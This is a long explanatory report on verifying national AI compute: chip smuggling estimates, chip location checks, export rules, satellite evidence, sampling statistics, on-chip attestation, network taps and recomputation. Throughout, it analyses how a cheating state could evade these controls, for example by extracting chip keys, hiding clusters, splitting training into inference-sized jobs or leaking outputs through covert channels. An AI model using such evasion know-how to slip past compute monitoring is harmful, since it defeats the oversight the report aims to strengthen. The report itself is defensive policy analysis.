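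Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though they state explicitly in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 turned out to be in a warehouse, the compute on Epoch's list would fall by two-fifths. Courts have so far confirmed little of what is on the list. One of the smaller cases, covering 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal.

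Bloomberg's reporters checked Megaspeed's chips much as a regulator would check a declaration. They compared the company's imports with the chips that Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites, and about 50,000 were unaccounted for. The comparison could not show where those chips were, and if they had gone to China, it came too late to stop them. A single visit is also weak protection. One broker's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but it is still on Epoch's list of smuggling cases.

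Smuggling also makes China's total hard to estimate. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented abroad to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a companion piece, Nick Corvino reached the same figure from demand. He calculated that China's AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any given moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and 30% would give 1.9 million, and he considers that whole range plausible, so the match between the two estimates must owe a good deal to luck. Public evidence could not contradict a Chinese declaration of either 2 million or 4 million H100-equivalents.

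### Asking a chip where it is

Inspectors cannot keep visiting every chip, but a chip with an internet connection can prove roughly where it is. The maker gives each chip a secret key. A verifier's server, at a known address, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature shows that this particular chip answered, and because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance. The server measures the time t between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed c is about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip's distance d from the server is limited to

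d ≤ c × t / 2

If a server receives a chip's answer four milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 km away. If that server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. When several servers are used, the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

An owner can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot speed the answer up. Even without added delay, chips seem too far away, because light in glass fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and internet cables rarely run straight. The verifier therefore needs servers fairly close to where it expects chips to be.

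A better way to cheat would be to extract the chip's key. Someone could copy the key from a chip in Malaysia to a cheap device there, which would keep responding after the chip was moved to China. The owner could also disconnect the chip, and the verifier would know that it had stopped responding but not why. Chips fail, and some data centres stay off the internet for good security reasons, so a missing response would require an inspection before anyone could draw a conclusion. Even when a chip is in the right place, this check doesn't show what it is computing.

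Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional monitoring software for its chips that data-centre operators could install. The software may help honest owners keep track of equipment, but smugglers have no reason to install it. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could implement the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in the answer, but his account is plausible because the technique needs a key in the chip, software that responds to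 requests and a network of servers, none of which is unusual technology.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Commerce could choose a location check, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also qualify under the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced. The objection is a good one, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to replace any that are missing.

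Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026, but it was close to doing so. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill. The last committee chairman whose consent was needed has since agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

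The requirement would apply to new exports and transfers, so most chips already abroad would stay outside it unless they changed hands. But if the world stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before a given date will make up only 38% of the stock one year later and 15% after two.

The act covers only chips outside the United States, which is a bigger limitation for an agreement between rivals. Most AI chips are inside the country, and the act would not require them to be verified. China would have to accept verification of its chips while learning nothing about American chips, so a treaty would need a reciprocal version.

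### Chips used from another country

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of AI chip importers as the United States tightened its controls on China, and how data centres there supplied computing power to Chinese customers. A location check would not detect this, because every chip is where its owner says it is.

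The Commerce Department released a rule against this practice on 15 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located and also covers indirect supply.

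Officials will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to these countries don't need a licence if the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

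Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across linked sites. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones, so it scores about 15,800 either way. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s in either format, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 draft reporting rule. The threshold is low enough that a customer renting enough chips to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time would far exceed it, because 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than ten years.

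The record-keeping and reporting requirements may be the most valuable part of the rule for a verifier. Exporters have to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The American companies exempt from the licence in the five countries must report monthly. Together, these records could show who rents a large part of the AI compute outside the United States. But most of them are based on what a data centre says about its own customers, and a customer could deceive the data centre by using a front company like the one in the Supermicro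 indictment.

The rule may also discourage honest answers. The department holds that supplying computing power to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. Many data centres will find this position surprising, and Morrison Foerster calls it contestable. A data centre that applies for a licence to continue would be telling the department about conduct it already regards as a violation.

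Malaysia may soon collect better evidence. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI processor imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The government could then check one figure against the other. If a data centre had imported 50,000 H100s but used only enough electricity to run 20,000, its operator would have to explain where the rest were, or why they were idle.

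### What a data centre reveals from outside

A large data centre is difficult to hide from a satellite. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Much of this equipment stands on the roof or beside the walls, where an analyst can count it. The size of the substation limits how much power the site can take from the grid. In many countries the owner also needs permits for the building, the grid connection and the backup generators, and the applications often state the planned power use.

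Power is only an indirect measure of compute, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosures of how much power its computing capacity draws into H100-equivalents. Capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, or from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. A megawatt therefore supported roughly 500 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900 in 2025. An analyst who measured the power correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate compute by almost a factor of two. Epoch handles this by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity contains the same mix of Nvidia chips as Nvidia was selling at about that time.

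Outside evidence is weakest on how a company divides its chips among uses. Epoch's 90% interval for SpaceXAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 runs from 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google owns a very large number of chips and outsiders do not know how many of them DeepMind uses. Satellite images cannot show this, since the same building may serve DeepMind, Google's search engine and outside customers.

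Observers keep up with the largest sites, even though these grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 it was 300,000. Outsiders can also find and size a big Chinese data centre, at least if nobody has tried hard to conceal it. Epoch's *AI chips* page reports an estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which puts it at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest.

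The record of smaller sites is poor. Epoch's databases of data centres and clusters cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a secondary report on Epoch's documentation. Applied to the stock at the end of 2025, that would leave at least 16 million H100-equivalents whose locations are not in the data. Most of these chips are not deliberately concealed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the compute it tracks, and those companies know where their chips are. A regulator could order them to disclose the locations, but it could not order a foreign government to do so. Federal Reserve staff (2026) consider even the known clusters in China a lower bound.

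Nobody can tell from these databases how many sites are missing. As Sastry and colleagues pointed out, a state could hide a cluster underground or inside an industrial plant. An aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so a large cluster in one might not stand out on the grid. The cluster would still need cooling equipment that is unusual for a smelter, and thousands of servers would have to be delivered. Intelligence agencies could look for these signs, but they would first need a reason to examine that smelter.

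### If 1% of the chips were missing

Suppose a verifier has accounted for all but 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that makers had sold by the end of 2025. At the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, the missing 200,000 would together perform 200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 15 days, or about a week if they trained with 8-bit numbers. If 1% of the estimated mid-2026 stock were missing instead, the 16-bit run would take nine days.

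The same calculation works for other quantities. The power figures assume that all the chips are H100s, at the 138 megawatts per 100,000 chips used earlier. Newer chips would need less power.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Time to 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 1 year | 6 months | 11 MW |
| 111,000 (Epoch's figure for the Megaspeed gap) | 0.6% | 26 days | 13 days | 153 MW |
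| 200,000 | 1% | 15 days | 7 days | 276 MW |
| 660,000 (Epoch's central smuggling estimate) | 3.3% | 4 days | 2 days | 911 MW |

All these times assume that the chips work as a single system, but most smuggled chips do not. Chinese sellers told reporters about orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and a company with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. To turn 200,000 scattered chips into a training cluster, a government would have to collect them in one place, which would make them much easier to find, or learn to train across many sites over slow connections.

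Public estimates of chip sales cannot detect a gap of 1%, since they are uncertain by tens of per cent. A registry based on serial numbers might detect it, if the makers cooperated and buyers reported resales honestly. Satellite and power data would help with larger gaps. Analysts would have a good chance of noticing the construction of a 276-megawatt site unless the state had disguised it. An 11-megawatt site looks like any other modest data centre, or can fit inside a factory. To rule out a year-long run on 8,000 chips, a verifier would have to account for 99.96% of the world stock, or else check what the chips it knows about are computing and accept some risk from the rest.

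## How verification systems are designed on paper

Since 2023 a small group of engineers and policy researchers has been designing systems to check what known chips are computing. They have built only a few of the parts, so their proposals are arguments about what should work.

### Shavit's design

Many later proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, wanted a state to be able to prove that its large training runs had followed agreed rules, without handing over its models or data.

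His design depends on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters in its memory. The chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) occasionally takes a snapshot of those parameters and logs a hash of it where the chip's owner cannot alter it. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the training data, code, settings, and checkpoints (copies of the whole model saved at intervals). Inspectors later pick chips at random and read their logs. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching snapshot and show where it belongs in a declared run. The inspectors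 then repeat a short stretch of that run, from one checkpoint to the next, to check whether they get nearly the same parameters.

If the developer had trained a secret model, some of its chips would contain hashes that match no declared run. The developer could invent a transcript for the secret model, but the false data and settings would have to produce each checkpoint from the one before when inspectors reran the training. Inventing such a transcript looks difficult, but nobody has proved that it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists how to test for code and data designed to fool such checks among the field's unsolved problems.

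The design also needs a chip registry, because inspectors cannot sample chips that they do not know about.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a developer divides its declared work into equal segments, a fraction f of them is false, and the verifier checks k segments at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

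1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 100 checks, it is 63%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/f checks.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a given level of confidence takes the same number of checks however much compute the verifier monitors, because the formula does not include the size of the pool. This holds for a fixed f, but a verifier is concerned with a fixed amount of hidden training, which is a smaller fraction of a larger pool. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^27 operations a year. A hidden run of 10^26 would be 8% of that, and 36 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Among 20 million H100-equivalents, the same run would be 0.04% of the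 year's work, and the verifier would need about 7,500 checks. An automated system could do that many, but human inspectors probably could not.

A verifier can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", which will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. With a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. If f is 0.1%, 300 checks give a 26% chance of detection, and the loss has to be almost four times the gain.

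These checks cannot find work that was left out of the declared pool. A training run on an undeclared cluster, for example, adds no segments to the pool, so f is zero however many segments are checked. Shavit's design can detect secret jobs on registered chips, because inspectors sample the chips' own logs, where such a job would leave hashes.

The formula can mislead even when the false work is in the pool. A cheating developer that can choose its segment sizes can put all the false work into a few very large segments, so the verifier has to weight its sample by compute. If the developer can predict which segments will be sampled, it will make sure they are clean, so it has to commit to its records before the verifier draws the sample. The formula also assumes that every check of a false segment exposes it. If only half do, 300 checks at f = 1% have a 78% chance of catching at least one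 false segment, instead of 95%.

False alarms are a bigger political problem. If one honest segment in a thousand fails its check because of a technical fault, 300 checks of a fully compliant state have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. The verifier therefore cannot treat every failure as a breach, and a state that is cheating will blame its failures on technical faults. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its typical faults, and agreeing beforehand on how an investigation would proceed. Both steps are sensible, but the second requires political negotiation as well as engineering.

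### RAND's six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by researchers at the American think tank RAND and two other institutions, is the broadest survey of the options. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. For scale, 5,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the European Union's threshold.

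The RAND group's verifier has to check that declarations are correct, that they are complete, and that the declared work followed the rules. A sensible cheat will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch it, so an excellent check on declared training runs does little good if nobody is looking for hidden clusters. The group then proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle do all the verification on its own.

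**Security features in the chips.** The chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis, which could expose falsely described jobs and undeclared ones. This layer relies on chips that their owner cannot secretly alter and a manufacturer that neither side suspects of helping the other.

**Network taps** copy the data that chips exchange, so the verifier can look for traffic that the declared work does not explain. Both sides have to vet the taps, and the verifier needs trusted computers to analyze the traffic. The verifier also needs a way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, which is an open research problem.

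**Analogue sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments measure how hard the chips are working without reading any data. The verifier recomputes samples of the declared work to confirm that it is real. It then adds up the compute that all the declared work should have taken and compares the total with what the sensors imply. This layer is the closest to ordinary compute reporting, because it tests the utilisation figure on which every hardware-based estimate depends. The comparison requires a good model of how much power each kind of work draws. If it were accurate only to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months. A state with ten such sites could hide enough work to reach the same total in two months.

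**Whistleblower programmes** let staff who know of a violation report it privately and receive protection or a reward. They could expose any kind of cheating and need no new technology. If 200 people knew about a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the sampling formula would give an 87% chance that at least one would. But a government can choose loyal people and threaten their families, in which case their decisions are not independent.

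**Interviews.** Inspectors question engineers separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. How well this works depends on how well the conspirators lie. The RAND group mentions better lie detection as a possible aid, but warns that governments could abuse it.

**National intelligence** agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. These methods can work without the other side's consent, and they may be the only way to find a cluster that nobody declared and no chip registry covers. The agencies' findings are hard for anyone else to check, which is a serious weakness when one government accuses another.

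The RAND group calls the layers "largely independent". If they were fully independent, six layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat would together have a 98% chance. But the taps and the sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their results, so one successful attack on those computers could defeat both. The three layers that depend on people also overlap, because a secret programme that keeps its staff small and loyal weakens all of them. The group expects states to be able to get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, verification would depend on the human layers, whose effectiveness the group describes as unclear.

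### Building the check into the chip

On-chip designs start from secure boot, in which the chip checks a digital signature on its system software at startup and refuses to run software that an approved party has not signed. That party is normally the manufacturer, although the RAND group thinks a verifier could take over the role. Since system software constrains everything the chip does afterwards, approved software could record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret key, a process called attestation.

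Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets two parties combine secrets for one agreed purpose. Each party encrypts its data so that only a particular program, running on particular hardware, can read it. Both can inspect the program before the hardware runs it and signs the result. A verifier could test a developer's model this way without seeing the model or revealing the test to the developer. If the program outputs only "pass" or "fail", very little can leak through its answer.

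Attestation could let compute reports use a measurement instead of an estimate. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that would report how much compute a training run used. They also propose encrypting the links between chips, which could help show which chips were working together. An inspector who knew how many chips were connected, and for how long, would have two of the four terms in the hardware formula for training compute without having to trust the developer.

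These designs depend on the chip reporting accurately. Someone who extracts the secret key can sign false reports, and the RAND group expects that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing. China also has little reason to believe a report signed by a chip from an American manufacturer. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that was nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust. By Cankaya's account, they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits, whereas an AI chip has billions of transistors.

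A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) removes the need to trust the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting a separate, auditable "Guarantee Processor" next to the chip to monitor it. One option is an "interlock", which sits in the chip's data path and could be a modified network card. The processor could then count the chip's operations and certify the total. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a drastic version that destroys the chip if someone tries to open the enclosure. The two sides would still have to trust the Guarantee Processor, but it is far simpler than an AI chip.

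### Watching the network instead

The retrofit that Cankaya proposed in June 2026 leaves existing AI chips alone and monitors what goes in and out of them. It works as follows:

1. A glass splitter on each optical fibre copies the traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. A simple device, the tap, hashes everything that passes.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The owner receives a copy of them and recalculates each one, to make sure that the verifier's tap is not smuggling out anything else.
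3. The owner stores the original traffic and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. The verifier picks hashes at random, at any later date. The owner takes the matching data into a sealed room on its own site.
5. Computers from each side repeat the declared job in that room and compare the result with what the tap recorded. If the computers agree, a very short verdict goes to both parties.

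If the owner cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but repeating the job gives a different result, the owner may have lied or recorded the settings incorrectly. If the two sides' computers produce different results, no verdict is released from the room and an investigation starts.

The scheme is attractive because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The only parts that both must trust are optical ones, such as splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. But the scheme needs a great deal of physical security. Someone has to watch who enters the building, what they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable.

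It also needs defences against traffic that bypasses the taps, for example as radio waves or signals in the power line. Cankaya aims to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second instead of eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. But the same leak could carry around 60 tokens of text a second, so the owner could still get answers out of a model it was secretly running.

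Cost depends heavily on where the taps go. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Those taps suit inference, because a small group of chips can answer users' queries on its own and sends out little except text. Training moves enormous amounts of data between chips. To monitor it, a verifier would need either one perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the fast internal links, and those taps are much harder to build. A compute threshold applies to training, so a system with only the cheap external taps monitors the less important activity, unless the verifier can prove that declared inference really is inference.

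### Repeating the declared work

Shavit's design, the taps and the sensor layer all end in recomputation. If the output of the second calculation exactly matches the first, the declaration for that segment is true. In practice, AI chips often give slightly different results for the same calculation, because they round at every step and the result depends on the order of the steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the chip works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

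Small mismatches between the original output and a verifier's rerun would give a cheat an excuse, and could even carry a hidden message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that these mismatches are predictable. A verifier can reproduce the output bit for bit if it knows the type of chip, the software versions, the model weights, how the work was split between chips, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be logged as a single number.

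For a fixed number of checks, dividing a training run into more segments reduces the compute needed for verification but increases the storage. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments. Checking 300 of them means repeating 3% of the run, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 88 days. With a million segments, 300 checks would take the same chips 21 hours. But the developer needs a checkpoint at the start of each segment. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, a checkpoint that training can resume from takes up roughly 10 terabytes. A leading AI company could store the 100 petabytes needed for 10,000 checkpoints, but storing the 10 exabytes needed for a million would be a serious expense.

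Choosing where to repeat a job is harder, since whoever repeats it has to handle the model, the code and the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, suggests a data centre that all parties trust and calls this "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines a similar facility with narrow-purpose verification hardware inside ordinary data centres. In Cankaya's design, each side, and ideally a third party, would install its own computers in the sealed room rather than share any machine, and the room would release only what all of them agreed on.

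A rival may have sabotaged even a government's own AI chips, so Cankaya proposes a precaution. A small, simple computer that the verifier trusts sends the job to a fast, untrusted machine but withholds the answer the developer claimed, so the fast machine cannot fake a match.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* sets out three ways to protect the developer's secrets during recomputation. The developer can do the work in an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can do it in an enclosure that the developer controls. The third option is for the developer to supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything about its private inputs.

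Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a sealed room, but they are slow. Cankaya uses a figure of 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An ordinary pass of that size takes less than a second. Proving only a random sample of requests makes the work manageable. If 100 out of 200,000 chips produced proofs, a day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. If the trend from small models continues, each proof would take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger.

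### Why hidden training should stand out

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a verifier who can repeat inference may be able to rule out training without inspecting any training. Inference is "compartmentalised", meaning that it splits into many small, independent jobs. The developer freezes the model's weights and code and commits to them with a hash. Anyone with the frozen files can then reproduce a given answer from the user's input and a modest amount of compute. The verifier limits the input and compute for each job and checks a random sample of jobs.

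Training would far exceed such limits. Suppose the verifier allows a million tokens of input per job, which is about 2 megabytes. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, one forward pass over that input takes 2 × 10^18 operations. Training the same model with 10^26 FLOP would take 50 million times the permitted compute and about 17 trillion tokens, which is 17 million times the permitted input.

The obvious way to cheat is to split the training run into 50 million pieces, each small enough to pass as inference. But each piece has to start from the parameters that the previous pieces produced, which are not in the frozen files and would have to arrive as input. The state of the training run is 10 terabytes, about 5 million times the limit. The cheat could compress it or send it less often, but would have to reduce the data sent by a factor of millions without ruining the training. *Verifiable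 constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* claims that even a training algorithm designed to pass the checks could not do so while carrying out a frontier run.

The argument is strong for large training runs on text. It is weaker for models that process video or control robots, because their inputs are much larger and would require looser limits. It is also weaker when inference is used to produce training data. A developer can use a declared cluster to generate millions of worked solutions, all through genuine inference, and train a model on the best ones in a small hidden cluster. Every check on the declared cluster would pass. The developer will also regularly want to replace the frozen weights with a newer model, so the verifier needs a separate way to find out how the newer model was trained.

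### Secrets, costs and dates

Few proposals put a price on anything. The figures that exist are partly estimates and partly targets.

| Route | What has to be trustworthy | Secrets at risk | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in or beside the chip | The manufacturer, the secret key and the protection against tampering | Models and data, if someone breaks the chip's security | No overall figure; owners may have to replace insecure chips | Years for new chips; under two years to design and test one retrofittable FlexHEG, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
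| Taps on the network | Optical parts, cabling and guards | Only hashes should leave, but a sabotaged tap could try to send more | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for outer taps; Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10%, ideally below 1% | Cankaya's target is weeks or months to deploy |
| Recomputation in a secure facility | At least one computer for each side, and the walls around them | All the sampled work, in readable form, inside the facility | Cankaya thinks three server racks per site might be enough | A few years of serious effort for a facility and data-centre hardware, according to Harack and colleagues |

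Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version of the hashing device in a few months. It would take much more work to produce a device that two intelligence services have tried and failed to break.

Recomputation carries the greatest risk for the developer. A leak of one kilobit per second is harmless if the secret is a whole model, but a new training method might fit in a few pages of text, which would leak in minutes. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits from the sealed room could matter. A malicious computer in the room could send one bit through a deliberate failure, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

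### Where the designers disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about trusting chips. The RAND group thinks on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and wants companies to develop open designs that outsiders can examine. Cankaya wants the field to "strongly de-prioritize" general-purpose chips that two rival states would both trust. Cankaya is probably right for an agreement within the next few years, since most of the chips such an agreement would cover already exist. The case for on-chip reporting is much better within one country, because a US regulator can reasonably trust Nvidia more than the Chinese government can.

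Designers also differ on what to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, can be verified now or in the near future. Cankaya expects such totals to be too coarse to stop covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. A reporting law needs less detail than that, but even a regulator who cares only about FLOP has to check some individual jobs, in case a developer has labelled training as inference.

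Some proposals would restrict the hardware instead of checking the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry text but not the constant updates that chips exchange in training. At 10 megabytes per second, one uncompressed update for a model with 1 trillion 8-bit parameters would take 28 hours. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's account of its own design, adds a router that sends each request to a random group, so that a cheater cannot choose which groups work together. These designs expose almost no secrets because nobody reads the traffic. But they assume that nobody will learn to train well over slow links, and developers have commercial reasons to try.

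Harack and colleagues assume the opposite, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres too. The RAND group suggests that it may be practical to set the threshold for verification even higher than thousands of chips, such as at hundreds of thousands. If Harack and colleagues are right about distributed training, a threshold that high would let a state split a forbidden run among uninspected sites.

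Opinions also differ on whether power use and similar signals can distinguish training from inference. The earlier MIRI report describes this as difficult against a determined state, and the RAND group treats it as a supplement. A commenter on the online version of Cankaya's proposal, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, would base an early system on these signals, arguing that a first defence only has to raise a warning. That is reasonable if the warning leads to an inspection, but if nothing follows, a cheat would learn which signals to disguise.

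The time estimates differ less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but think states could verify them within a few years if they made a serious effort. The earlier MIRI report says the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of research first. Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months is for installing a system once the design is finished.

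A more sceptical essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets out what inference checks would have to achieve for its author to be confident that they would slow training substantially. They would have to account for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes so that no hidden training could accumulate, or cut the capacity for hidden messages in its output to below 0.01%. Cankaya expects wiping the working memory of a group of servers to take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks to take hours.

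## What experiments and prototypes have tested

Researchers have begun to measure how well parts of these designs work. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all ran on a single AI chip or one server with up to eight chips.

### Proving how a model was trained

The oldest line of work is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. As in Shavit's later design, the developer saves checkpoints and a record of its training data, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues tried this on small image classifiers. Other researchers soon showed that a developer could forge records that passed the check.

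*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested ways to check a developer's claims about the data used to train a model. A model fits examples slightly better just after training on them than it does later, so a verifier with the model's checkpoints can test whether the model saw a given example when the developer said it did. The checks caught the known attacks on proof-of-learning, but the experiments used language models far smaller than today's largest.

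*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research showing that someone cheating can pass one zero-knowledge proof of inference using few resources. It also points out that proof-of-training protocols depend on the operator's cooperation, so they cannot detect a model the operator hides.

### Repeating inference and training

To get an exact match, a verifier has to know the conditions under which the chip did the work. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that tolerates rounding differences. The verifier sends queries to a provider with randomness switched off, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, and replays them on a trusted copy of the model. Rounding changes only an occasional token, while the wrong model or settings cause repeated differences that show up in a random sample of answers. A small case study applied the check to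 companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It is one of the few trials on services outside the researchers' control, although it did not test the check against a provider determined to cheat.

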